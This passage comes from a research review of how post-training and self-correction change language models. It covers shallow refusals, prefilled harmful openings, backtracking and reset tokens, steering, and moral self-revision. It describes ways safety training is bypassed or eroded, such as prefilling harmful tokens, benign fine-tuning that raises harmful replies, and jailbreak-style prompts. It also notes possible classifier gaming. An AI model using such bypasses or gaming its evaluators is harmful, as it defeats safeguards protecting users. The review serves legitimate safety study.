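The experiment doesn't explain why the developers' own fine-tuning made authorship judgements worse. That fine-tuning used about 940,000 conversations and changed all the weights. Laubrock's smaller version without added judgements left the answers close to the base model's.

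### Right answers with a wrong lean inside

In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) found that late training can perfect a model's answers while making its internal processing worse. Deng studied pairs of prompts that are almost identical but have opposite correct answers. Suppose one prompt states that a gate is open, the other that it is not open, and both ask whether Ana can walk through. At each layer ℓ, Deng converted the activations into scores for the two possible answers and calculated the margin between them, here the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". Subtracting one prompt's margin from the other's cancels any general preference for "yes":

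*D*(ℓ) = margin for "open" − margin for "not open"

The figures below are invented.

| Layer | Margin, "open" | Margin, "not open" | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Final | +3.0 | −2.0 | +5.0 |

The final layer gives the right answer to both prompts, but the middle layer leans towards the wrong one. Deng calls the deepest such lean the "wrong-dip". It occurs while the model is still computing a single token, and later layers overturn it, so it is not a commitment. But it can affect behaviour. When Deng moved activations from the middle layers into a neutral prompt, they pushed the model towards the wrong word.

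Deng then fine-tuned models on tasks of this kind in two main ways. One rewarded only the right answer. The other added a penalty whenever the layers between 30 and 85 percent of the way through the model leaned towards the wrong answer:

*L* = *L*(answer) + λ · *L*(wrong lean)

The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. Because the training directly reduced the converted scores, Deng checked the result by again moving activations into a neutral prompt. The table gives the size of the lean on that measure.

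| Model | Before fine-tuning | Answers only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.129 | 0.360 | 0.043 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.230 | 0.378 | 0.068 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.049 | 0.021 | −0.061 |

Training on answers alone gave all three models perfect accuracy on new examples, but it increased the lean in both Qwen models, nearly tripling it in the smaller one. The penalty cut the lean by 67 percent in the smaller Qwen model and 70 percent in the larger, and accuracy stayed at or near 100 percent. Checking only the answers would therefore have shown almost no difference between the two kinds of training. In Llama, the lean was already small, and training on answers alone did not increase it.

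A wrong lean in the middle layers matters if something later damages the layers that correct it. Deng removed the contribution of the last 15 percent of layers in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. This changed 11 percent of answers in the third of pairs with the largest lean and none in the third with the smallest. The penalty also helped the larger Qwen model withstand compression of its middle layers. The compressed model got 94.3 percent of pairs right after training with the penalty, compared with 87.2 percent after training on answers alone.

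However, the original model got only 69.6 percent right after the same compression, even though it leaned less than the model trained on answers alone, so a larger lean doesn't always mean a more fragile model. The evidence comes mainly from short paired prompts with one-word answers, and only the larger Qwen model had several training runs.

Deng trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B to reverse a preference, and both learned to give the new answer every time. Qwen kept the old preference in its middle layers and overrode it in layers near the end, while Llama switched to the new one in earlier layers. The same training at the same stage thus produced something close to a surface correction in Qwen and a deeper change in Llama.

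### Timing or target?

The evidence that the target of training matters is cleaner than the evidence about timing. Deng's two main kinds of fine-tuning used the same model, data and stage of training, and differed only in whether the training signal covered the middle layers. That difference alone accounts for the gap between a lean of 0.360 and one of 0.043. By contrast, Sam and colleagues could not change the timing of the safety data without also changing its amount.

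Which layers training can change also matters. Deng fine-tuned only the last quarter of the smaller Qwen model's layers, which gave lower accuracy than training all the layers and did not reduce the lean. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) found something similar in a model that runs a text through the same layers four times. A small set of trainable weights that acted only on the last pass raised the number of lines the model could work through from 2.5 to 21.6 when added at layer 6. At layer 20, the number rose only to 2.6, although the model had learned the format of the answer. When the weights at layer 20 acted on every pass, the number reached at least 24, because the middle layers could use the change on the next pass.

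Being able to change the middle layers is not enough for a deep correction, though. Deng's training on answers alone could alter every layer of the Qwen models, but it left the wrong lean in place because nothing in the training signal discouraged it. A signal aimed at the internal process makes a deep correction more likely, but it isn't required. Supervised fine-tuning scores only the model's text, yet it repaired how the middle layers of Apertus and OLMo 2 handle negated statements.

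Timing may matter more for how long a correction lasts. Sam and colleagues trained their models further on harmless data to see whether the effects of safety training lasted, but Deng did not test whether the wrong lean returns after such training. A fair comparison would apply the same penalty for the same number of steps to two copies of a model, one during pretraining and the other after it, and then train both on unrelated material. If the later correction faded faster, intervening late would have made it less durable, even though it had reached the same layers.

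## Refusals and restarts within a reply

Post-training also teaches models to refuse harmful requests. A refusal may run to several hundred tokens, but the training mostly changes the first few. If a reply starts badly, the model may continue it. Some developers have therefore trained models to correct themselves after harmful text has begun, by stopping and starting the reply again.

### Refusals that depend on their opening words

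In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two small assistants. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma assistant began 96.7 percent of its replies with "I am unable".

These stock phrases can prevent most harmful replies even in models with no safety training. The base version of Llama gave harmful replies to 68.6 percent of the instructions, and the base version of Gemma to 85.4 percent. When the researchers made the replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", those figures fell to 2.1 and 1.0 percent. The base models had already learned from pretraining how a text with that opening usually continues. Safety training could therefore reduce harmful replies by teaching a model little more than how to begin its reply.

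To find out whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues ran the same harmful answers through each assistant and its base model. At every token, they measured how far the two models' predictions for the next token differed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ *P*_trained(*v*) log [ *P*_trained(*v*) / *P*_base(*v*) ]

The sum runs over every possible next token *v*, and D is 0 when the models agree exactly. If there were only two possible tokens, and the base model gave each a probability of 0.5 while the trained model gave them 0.9 and 0.1, D would be about 0.37. In both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model's predictions were similar to the base model's.

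Ordinary training methods do little to prevent this. The example answers people write for training don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. RLHF scores only the model's own replies, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a bad start for training to penalise. Refusals learned this way proved easy to undo.

### How a rare reply can be easy to continue

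The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. This is the chain rule. Grouping the tokens into an opening and a remainder gives:

*P*(reply) = *P*(opening) × *P*(remainder | opening)

The product is small if either factor is small. The table shows this with invented figures for one harmful reply.

| Model | Harmful opening | Harmful remainder, given that opening | Whole harmful reply |
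|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Shallow refusal | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% |
| Deeper refusal | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |

The last two models would get the same safety score on a test that counts harmful replies. They differ only when a reply starts with a harmful opening, because the model with the shallow refusal then completes the reply nine times out of ten.

"Shallow" here describes where in the text a change occurs, so a shallow change is not necessarily a surface correction. Even a change to three tokens can alter what the model does, because someone who asks for dangerous instructions and gets a refusal receives no instructions. The change alters the model's tendency to start a harmful reply but leaves its tendency to continue one unchanged.

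*ShallowDefend* (2026) deliberately uses a few tokens to influence what the model writes next. Its model writes an assessment, then a token that records its decision, and then the reply. The training changed the model's predictions mainly during the assessment and around the decision token, and the effect faded afterwards. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe, depending on the new decision.

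### Why training concentrates on the start

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) attributes shallow refusals to how the training signal spreads over a reply. An early token influences the prediction of every later one, so the weights that produce it receive signals from many parts of the loss, whereas a late token contributes to little besides its own prediction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the divergence between the assistant and the base model was about 1.8 at early positions and 0.5 at late ones.

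They then intervened while the assistant was writing, lowering the scores of tokens the base model favoured more than the assistant did. This raised the divergence throughout the reply. The share of badly started replies that turned out harmful fell from 47.5 to 0.2 percent, so later positions do affect safety. But the tokens the base model favoured were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. Some of what Bach and colleagues count as incomplete safety training may therefore have little to do with safety.

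*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. A base model can already finish a refusal once it has begun, so training on the later tokens of an example refusal changes it little. The standard loss for a token with probability *p* is −log *p*, and the push it gives to that token's score is 1 − *p*. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05 and a later word a probability of 0.95, the push is 0.95 for the first word and only 0.05 for the later one.

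The proof assumes that these later probabilities approach 1. In the two Llama models Lyu and colleagues measured, the probabilities levelled off at around 0.5, which would still leave about half the maximum push. The mechanism can therefore explain why training favours the opening, but not why later positions would hardly change.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, considers training that scores the harmfulness of a whole reply. The training signal at position *t* is a covariance:

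*g*ₜ = Cov( E[harm | text up to *t*], ∇ log *P*(token *t* | earlier text) )

The first term is the expected harm given everything written so far, including token *t*. The second is the change in the weights that would make that token more likely. Suppose the first ten tokens already make it certain that a judge will call the reply harmful. The eleventh token can't change the expected harm, so the covariance is zero and the model learns nothing from that position. Young calls the point where harm is settled the harm horizon.

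This resembles the commitment boundary in reasoning, except that it depends on the judge as well as the model. If the judge credits a reply that begins badly but recovers, the harm isn't settled so early, and later tokens can again receive a signal.

### Training a refusal to reach further

Qi and colleagues tried to supply the missing lesson with replies that start badly and then recover. They collected 256 sets of a harmful request *x*, a harmful answer *h* and a refusal *r*. In half of the training examples, the refusal came directly after the request. In the other half, it came after the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer, with *k* chosen at random from 1 to 100. A list of instructions might break off after a few words and turn abruptly into "I cannot fulfill your request". The model learned to produce the refusal but not the harmful words before it:

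L = −α E[log *P*(*r* | *x*, *h*₁…*h*ₖ)] − (1 − α) E[log *P*(*y*′ | *x*′)]

The second term trains the model on its own earlier answers *y*′ to harmless requests *x*′, so that it does not start refusing everything. The researchers set α, the weight of the safety examples, to 0.2.

They applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had already completed its developer's full safety training. When a reply contained the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued with harmful content in 42.1 percent of cases, and the retrained one in 2.8 percent. With 40 harmful tokens, the figures were 57.0 and 4.5 percent. Retraining also increased the model's divergence from the base model at later token positions. On a general test of helpfulness, its win rate against an older model fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

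The test closely resembled the training, but the retrained model also lost less of its safety than the original did when the researchers trained both on harmless data. A few hundred examples, added at the end of post-training, changed a tendency that all the earlier safety training had left in place.

A separate experiment supports the idea that the original refusals depended on their opening words. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5 to 23.4 percent. When Qi and colleagues repeated the training with a strong penalty for changing the first five tokens, the rate rose only to 3.2 percent, and the summaries were almost as good. The same training barely reduced the Gemma assistant's safety, with or without the penalty, so its refusals may have been less fragile.

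Training can also reach later tokens without recovery examples. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) kept the DPO loss and changed the order of the examples. They counted a preference pair as easy if the untrained model's own reply was closer in meaning to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. Training ran from easy to hard in three stages, and each stage used the model from the previous stage as its frozen reference. They started from three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose built-in refusals had been removed, so any safety had to come from the new training.

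They measured how strongly the training suppressed each token of an unsafe reply:

δ(*t*) = log *P*_before(token *t*) − log *P*_after(token *t*)

At positions 20 to 100, the average was 3.3 after ordinary DPO, which makes a token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 after the ordered version, which makes it about 8,000 times less likely. Even ordinary DPO therefore affected tokens well beyond the opening in these models. The behavioural results matter more, because a lower probability for one particular harmful text could mean that the model would word the same content differently. On three sets of harmful requests that differed from the training data, the share of harmful replies fell from 23.5 percent with ordinary DPO to 9.9 percent with the ordered version.

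Replacing the reference model between stages may explain part of the improvement, because it lets the trained model drift further from its starting point. But a version that ordered the examples and kept a fixed reference achieved 9.7 of the 13.6 points of improvement. All the versions were applied equally late in training, so timing can't explain why ordinary DPO did worse.

### A token for starting again

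In recovery training, the bad opening remains in the reply. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, gave models a way to discard it. They added a special reset token to the vocabulary, which works as follows:

1. The model writes its reply as usual, and at every position it can choose the reset token instead of a word.
2. If it does, it starts a new reply. The abandoned text stays in its context, so the new reply can take account of it.
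3. When the model has finished, the program deletes everything up to and including the reset token and gives the user the rest.

The researchers began with base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In supervised fine-tuning, they took unsafe answers from a public dataset and used a safety classifier to find an opening that was already recognisably unsafe. They trained the models to follow such an opening with the reset token and a safe answer, without training them to write the unsafe opening. This taught the models what a reset looks like, but on the test prompts Gemma reset in just 2.4 percent of replies and Llama in 0.2 percent, and safety improved only slightly.

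DPO then taught them when to reset, using two kinds of preference pair:

| Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Unsafe opening, reset, safe answer | The whole unsafe answer |
| Safe answer | Safe opening, reset, unsafe answer |

After this stage, Gemma reset in 60.6 percent of replies to the test prompts and Llama in 49.9 percent. The comparison models were trained on the same data in the same stages but had no reset token. The table gives the share of unsafe replies to 1,033 prompts, first when the program always picked the most likely token and then when it sampled at random.

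| Model | Most likely token, no resets | Most likely token, with resets | Random sampling, no resets | Random sampling, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.8% | 6.1% | 25.2% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.2% | 1.5% | 14.4% | 2.8% |

Resets helped most under random sampling, where bad openings are more common. A single reply from a model with resets was safer than the safer of two replies from a model without them. But the same classifier helped select the training examples and judged the results, so the models may have learned partly to score well on it.

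Many resets were unnecessary. Llama reset in half of its replies, although the comparison model gave unsafe replies to only about one prompt in twenty. When asked for a tutorial on spreading fake news, Llama wrote "I'm not sure I'm the best person to write that tutorial", then reset and refused more formally. It also failed to reset in some replies that needed it, such as a message in which a film director threatens to ruin an actor's career unless she complies with his sexual demands.

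On these prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first word, and the amount of useful text the system delivered in a given time fell by about 12 percent. When resets were slightly discouraged, most of this slowdown disappeared, with little loss of safety. In ordinary conversations the models almost never reset, and their general ability did not clearly suffer.

### Deleting only the faulty passage

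Starting again is wasteful if only one sentence in several pages is faulty. In *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025), the model instead marks the faulty passage, repeats it, writes a replacement and carries on. In one example, the model writes of a good leader, "He is smart and confident," then changes "He" to "They" and leaves the rest of the answer unchanged.

The researchers tested Gemma2 9B on 100 replies that began helpfully and then turned harmful. The ordinary assistant continued harmfully in 52 percent of cases, compared with 45 percent for a version trained to reset and 9 percent for the version trained to replace passages. The last version had an advantage because its training examples were built in much the same way as the test.

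Scores on two mathematics tests hardly changed, and Sel and colleagues concluded that the method did not make the model less useful. A follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), found a drop in quality that those tests had not detected. In ordinary conversations, a judge preferred the standard assistant over a model trained on the earlier data by 71.8 to 28.2 percent. The researchers fixed this by inserting harmful passages into the model's own good answers, so that the correct continuation was text the model would naturally write.

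The newer method also does not require the model to repeat the faulty passage. The model names the type of fault and the number of tokens to delete, and a separate program removes those tokens from what the user sees. The deleted tokens stay in the model's context, as they do after a reset.

After training on examples, the model goes through reinforcement learning on its own replies, with another language model as critic. The rewards are:

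| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Safe throughout, no deletion | +1.0 |
| Harmful passage deleted, good continuation | +1.0 |
| Harmful passage deleted, poor or unsafe continuation | −0.2 |
| Harmless passage deleted | −0.5 |
| Harmful passage left in | −1.0 |

A reply that turns harmful and then recovers gets the same reward as one that was safe from the start. Training therefore strongly encourages the model to repair harmful passages but does little to discourage it from writing them, beyond the risk that a repair will fail.

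The researchers tested how much of the improvement depended on deletion by preventing the trained model from producing the tokens that trigger deletion. They measured the share of harmful replies to a set of harmful requests from real users.

| Model | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 24% |
| Reinforcement learning without deletion | 22% |
| Deletion learned from examples only | 14% |
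| Deletion learned from examples and reinforcement learning | 1% |
| The same model, deletion blocked mid-reply | 7% |
| The same model, deletion blocked throughout | 18% |

About three quarters of the improvement over the ordinary assistant disappeared when the model could not delete. It had become somewhat less likely to write harmful passages, but mostly it had learned to remove them. The effect was milder when Zhang and colleagues strongly discouraged resets in Llama. The rate of unsafe replies doubled to about 3 percent, still below the comparison model's 5.2 percent. Their setting may not have prevented every reset, so the two results are hard to compare.

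*Self-ReSET* (2026) applies the same idea to chains of thought. It trains reasoning models to recover from their own unsafe reasoning and tests them on chains of thought that already contain unsafe passages of different lengths.

### Recovery that nobody trained

Llama-3.3-70B, the model that returned to a probability question despite steering, sometimes restarts its answer without any such training. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked five models to explain things such as how to organise a closet, and steered them at every token towards unrelated topics. They set the steering strength so that a first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

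Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted in 7.4 percent of replies, with phrases such as "Wait, I made a mistake!", and improved on its first attempt in 3.8 percent. The other four models, all smaller, improved in fewer than 1 percent. The researchers found no restarts in 7,892 replies generated without steering. They counted only explicit restarts, so a reply that drifted back to the topic without comment would not be included in these figures.

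The recovery was often incomplete. In the probability example, relevance rose from 0 to 75, but the new explanation still mentioned Snell's law, which describes how light bends. The researchers also tracked 26 internal features associated with self-correction. These were 4.4 times as active as normal while the model was off topic, and still 2.1 times as active after it had restarted. Switching them off reduced restarts by a quarter, so they play some part in restarting, although it is unclear what each feature represents. The steering continued throughout, so a reply can largely recover while the cause of the error is still present. For the same reason, the leftover mention of Snell's law and the raised activity don't show that the model had kept an earlier decision of its own.

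McKenzie and colleagues then separated detecting the error from correcting it. They took the off-topic beginnings of steered replies and had the model continue them without steering. It restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 percent of cases and succeeded in about 95 percent of those attempts. Under steering, it restarted in 2 to 3 percent of comparable cases and succeeded about half the time. The off-topic text alone was therefore enough to trigger a restart, without special access to the model's internal state, but steering made a good second attempt harder.

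Part of the model's recovery after a restart came from having relevant text to continue. Under steering, its text scored 8.7 for relevance with nothing before it, 30.4 after a relevant passage that the researchers supplied, and 54.5 after its own restarts. Restarting may help beyond providing relevant words, but the researchers had selected replies that recovered, which would raise the last score anyway.

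### What lets a late correction work

In all these cases, the model reads the error before it writes the next token. Zhang and colleagues suggest that judging a reply it has partly written may be easier for a model than foreseeing the problem from the request. The unsteered Llama fits this suggestion, since it restarted after reading a bad beginning but never restarted in its normal replies.

Noticing an error is of limited use if the model has to build on it. Language models tend to continue a text in the way it began, so a bad opening strongly influences what follows. A reset token breaks that continuity by marking the earlier text as abandoned, and deleting that text keeps it from the user. But Qi and colleagues trained a model to switch to a refusal with the harmful words still in place, so discarding the draft is not strictly necessary.

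The model must also make a better decision the second time, and copying the form of a correction doesn't guarantee that. McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of replies that go off topic, admit the mistake and recover. The more such examples it saw, the more often it restarted under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the reply stayed the same. They did not steer the model during training, so it never practised recovering while being steered. By contrast, the model that practised on its own errors, with a critic judging each repair, cut its rate of harmful replies from 24 to 1 percent.

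Trained backtracking is a sound counterexample for decisions within a single reply, because the correction came after the harmful text and changed what the model went on to do. A defender of the original claim could say that none of these corrections was really late, since a model that goes on to reset could still change its answer and so was never committed to the harmful reply. But the model gave harmful replies 18 percent of the time when it was blocked from deleting, compared with 1 percent when it could delete. In most of those replies, the harmful outcome would have been final without the deletion.

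Backtracking is a weaker counterexample for dispositions, because the model's tendency to write harmful passages largely survived. Whether that matters depends partly on where the corrector is. An external filter can fail or be missing while the model keeps running, but the ability to backtrack is in the model's weights, so it is present wherever the model runs. Backtracking still requires a program to delete the text, and the model has to recognise the fault. Zhang and colleagues expect invented facts and faulty reasoning to be harder to recognise than unsafe text, which is often obvious once written.

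## Models asked to revise their own drafts

A model that backtracks catches its error while it is still writing the reply. In self-correction, the model finishes a draft and is then asked to improve it. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the request gives only a general aim, such as avoiding stereotypes. Other requests include feedback from a person or another model about what is wrong.

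Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* that a model asked to be more moral finds a shortcut to acceptable output without really reducing the immorality in its activations. This proposal, which they called the superficial hypothesis, matches the claim examined here almost word for word.

### Better answers, similar activations

The researchers tested Mistral 7B, an open model without safety training, on three benchmarks. Winogender measures gender bias by having the model fill in a pronoun in a sentence about, say, a secretary and a visitor. Only "they" counts as unbiased. BBQ covers other stereotypes, with questions such as which of two friends, one gay and one pansexual, probably takes good care of children. The researchers used only questions that the context doesn't answer, so the right answer was always that nobody can tell. To measure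 toxicity, they had the model complete sentences from *RealToxicityPrompts*.

The model had five rounds on the multiple-choice tasks and ten on toxicity. The opening prompt already asked for an unbiased or non-toxic answer. Later prompts on the multiple-choice tasks told the model to review its choice and keep it if it was very confident, while those on toxicity told it to write a completion less toxic than the last.

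Scores on all three benchmarks were higher than in runs without these instructions. But the multiple-choice scores peaked in the first round, before the model had an answer to revise. Only the toxicity scores kept improving over several rounds, so they are the only evidence here about late correction.

To measure toxicity inside the model, Liu and colleagues trained a probe on online comments and compared the model's activations with the probe's direction. The result can range from 0 to 2, and lower is better. In the later layers, it ranged from about 0.98 to 1.03. To measure bias, they compared the activations with those of ten stereotyped sentences, such as one that refers to a nurse as "her". The gap between runs with and without the instructions was again small.

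They also examined the attention and the neurons in each layer separately. Attention, which carries information from one position in the text to another, became less toxic or biased over the rounds. But on the multiple-choice tasks, the neurons ended up more biased than in runs without instructions, even though the answers were better. The researchers concluded that the instructions had changed how the model connected words but had left its stored stereotypes in place.

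### The goalkeeper

In one of their examples, which began as a news report, the model first wrote that US Soccer had suspended the goalkeeper Hope Solo for six months for calling Sweden's women's team "a bunch of cowards" after a quarter-final at the Rio Olympics. When the prompt asked for something less toxic, the model repeated the sentence and added that many people had found the statement toxic and insensitive, and that Solo had apologised. In the third round, it kept all this and added that the suspension resulted from her behaviour and its effect on the team and the sport. In the fourth, it added that her actions had caused controversy and brought the sport negative attention. It added another comment in the fifth round, and the text then stayed the same until the tenth, with the insult included in every version.

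Liu and colleagues sampled 300 prompts and found that revisions followed a similar course in 87 percent of them. The model tended to append inoffensive text and repeat the toxic phrase. In the other cases, it gave no meaningful answer, repeated the question or never changed its text. None of these categories covers a revision that removed the toxic phrase, so either no revision did or the 87 percent includes some that did.

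The goalkeeper example is a poor test because the insult is reported speech. A report of the suspension has to give the reason for it, so removing the quotation would have made the report worse. Adding that people objected to the remark is roughly what an editor might do. If the model itself had called the team cowards, the same revisions would have been a clear failure. The falling toxicity scores can't show which kind of case was more common, since an automatic score may drop just because the insult makes up less of a longer text.

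### Does the measure track the decision?

The difference between 0.98 and 1.03 is not obviously negligible, even though it looks tiny on a scale from 0 to 2. A cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, so the figures are presumably 1 minus a cosine, which would make the two cosines 0.02 and −0.03. Mistral 7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and in a space that large the cosine between two random directions is typically only about 0.016, positive or negative.

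The researchers also measured activations on the model's input, which in later rounds includes its earlier drafts. A model has to represent a toxic phrase to remove it, so we should expect some toxicity in these activations even when the next draft will be clean.

In an experiment on Winogender, the model chose the unbiased pronoun 63.3 percent of the time when given a general instruction to avoid stereotypes, and 64.2 percent when the instruction mentioned gender. When told to answer "they", it chose the unbiased pronoun every time, yet the measured bias did not disappear. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that a model can make moral decisions while the immorality remains. But they counted the bias as completely removed only at a similarity of −1, which would require activations that point in exactly the opposite direction from those of the stereotyped sentences. An unbiased sentence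 about a nurse shares most of its content with a biased one, so no ordinary correction could reach that value.

The model may well have been as biased as before and just copied the answer from the prompt. But its choice of pronoun still changed, and in a multiple-choice test the choice is the decision. Liu and colleagues use "superficial" to mean that the model decides better without recognising what was wrong before. A surface correction would leave the decision in place, so a changed answer can be superficial in their sense without being a surface correction.

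The researchers also trained a classifier to predict, from small differences in the measure across the first 28 layers, whether one wording of the instruction would fix an answer that another wording had left wrong. The classifier was right 88 to 98 percent of the time. As with DPO and toxicity, a small internal change can accompany a large change in behaviour.

### Why a superficial method might work

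The same group then asked why self-correction works at all. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs*, offered an explanation that they developed further in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025). They treat the reply as depending on a hidden "concept", moral or immoral, that the input activates:

*P*(reply | input) = Σ *P*(reply | concept, input) × *P*(concept | input)

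The sum is over two concepts, moral and immoral. Suppose a model writes an insult 60 percent of the time under the immoral concept and 5 percent under the moral one (the figures are invented). If both concepts are equally likely, the chance of an insult is 32.5 percent. An instruction that makes the moral concept 90 percent likely cuts that chance to 10.5 percent, but the rates under each concept don't change. On this account, self-correction can change what a model writes in one conversation but not its disposition.

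As the instructions accumulate, the replies vary less. In experiments with Zephyr-7B, toxicity levelled off after about six rounds on average, while multiple-choice answers settled in the first round. Text that has stopped changing may still be bad, as the goalkeeper report was. The effect also depends on later instructions. When the researchers inserted immoral instructions in rounds 2, 5 and 8, the model's activations immediately became much more toxic, even when all the earlier instructions had been moral.

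In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can identify their own improvements. They drew two completions at random from the same series of revisions and asked Mistral-7B which was less toxic. The model's accuracy was lower than the rate at which revision had reduced toxicity. They concluded that a model can make a text less toxic without being able to identify the less toxic version. The two rates are hard to compare, however, because the reduction is measured between the first and last rounds, whereas a random pair may come from neighbouring rounds with almost identical text.

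The researchers also concluded that models make poor use of outside feedback, but their toxicity scores suggest otherwise. Mistral-7B averaged 0.053 without correction, 0.043 with intrinsic self-correction, and 0.022 with feedback from a DeepSeek model. They based this conclusion on the activations, which hardly changed when they removed the feedback from the input. If feedback can halve toxicity while hardly changing the activation measure, that measure misses something important.

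There is better evidence that models often correct an answer without understanding the fault. *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that had successfully corrected a BBQ answer could also answer a yes-or-no question about whether a text stereotyped a particular group. It could in only 63 to 67 percent of cases. Llama-3.2-3B answered 61 to 63 percent of such questions correctly overall, so correcting and diagnosing seem to be largely separate abilities.

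The researchers also trained small models on short descriptions of BBQ situations. Leaving out the sentence that named the stereotype nearly always improved self-correction, while leaving out the sentence about how to act made it much worse. This kind of shortcut is easy on BBQ because a model that always answers "can't tell" gets full marks on the questions they used.

### Measuring the revision itself

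In *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied six models of roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations over only the words of its own reply, before and after revision, and subtracted one average from the other. This is a different team from the one that studied toxic neurons in GPT-2.

Most of the effect came from the first revision. Average toxicity fell from 0.573 to 0.191 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.222 to 0.062 in one version of Zephyr. Three more rounds lowered these figures only to 0.154 and 0.047. The change in activations pointed partly in the direction that separates toxic from non-toxic text, even when the researchers computed that direction from an unrelated dataset. A request to make the reply more concise produced a change that matched this direction less closely.

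Less toxic text naturally has less toxic activations, so the match alone doesn't show that the internal change caused the new behaviour. To test this, Lee and colleagues used the change to steer the models while they processed an ordinary prompt with no request for revision. In all six models, steering reduced toxicity more than the revision prompt did, so the internal change can produce the behaviour. The comparison favours steering, however, because the researchers report its best result over many layers and strengths.

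Their example also shows a revision that changed the story itself instead of only adding a sentence. In the draft, a narrator punches someone and then kicks them in a rage. In the revision, the kick is a panicked movement by the victim. The narrator still throws the punch, because the prompt began with it, but the toxicity score fell from 0.975 to 0.001, so the score evidently misses a good deal of violence.

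Revision made stories less moral at least as effectively as it made them more moral. When the prompt asked for an action that breaks social norms, the average moral score of the models' stories fell from between 0.85 and 0.91 to below 0.09. Self-correction follows the request, so it improves a reply only if the request is a good one.

### Small models without their refusals

Keeping the offending phrase was defensible in the goalkeeper example, but keeping dangerous instructions in a draft is much harder to defend. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs*, studied critique and revision in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first removed a direction in the activations that produces refusals, to separate the effect of revision from that of earlier safety training. They then gave each model 90 harmful requests, 15 from each of six categories,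 and asked it to answer, criticise its answer, and rewrite the answer in light of the criticism. The rewriting prompt included an instruction to refuse if the request itself was harmful.

The two Llama-based models improved most. One of them, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, removed all harmful content in several categories. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 improved much less, mainly because their critiques did not identify the harm. Some critiques recommended changes that could have made a harmful answer more dangerous.

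Llama-3.1 had a different problem, which arose at the rewriting stage. It often identified the harm in its critique, but then kept the harmful content and added warnings around it. This is the clearest case of a surface correction in research on self-correction, because a user who ignores the warnings still gets the dangerous information.

The weaker models seem to have had an ability they did not use. After its refusals were removed, Qwen-2.5 still answered 82.1 percent of multiple-choice questions about illegal activities correctly. But its score on judging everyday actions fell from 73.7 to 53.7 percent, close to chance, because it almost always answered that nothing was wrong. The researchers suspect that the procedure kept the model from using its moral knowledge. If so, some of the failures reflect damage from the procedure rather than a limit of self-correction.

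### Larger models and more specific criticism

Revision also works in models that still have their safety training. Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026), in *Statutory AI*, collected replies to 1,000 prompts written to get around such training. Each model then revised its replies, either in four rounds of critique and revision based on general principles, as in constitutional revision, or in a single round based on articles of the French penal code chosen to fit the request. The table gives the share of replies that GPT-5 judged harmful.

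| Model | First draft | General principles, four rounds | Specific laws, one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |
| Qwen 30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |

A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found more harm but ranked the methods in the same order. The laws may not fully explain the better result. A classifier had already identified the kind of offence before the revision, and the revision prompt explicitly ruled out harmful content even in fiction, which is a common disguise for harmful requests.

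Many of these corrections changed the reply in substance, because replacing harmful help with a refusal changes what the model does for the user. They did not change the models' dispositions, so the same models would still produce drafts like those in the first column whenever nobody asked for a revision.

In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models score their own drafts from 1 to 5 on each of 10 or 12 principles and revise those that scored badly on any of them. The drafts were already fairly good, because the models had seen the principles before writing. On one set of prompts, revision reduced violations from 10.4 to 2.0 percent for GPT-4.1-mini and from 16.9 to 6.0 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5. But a model can satisfy some of the principles, such as one calling for a historical parallel from outside the West, by adding text. Success on such a principle doesn't show that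 a model can take back something it has already written.

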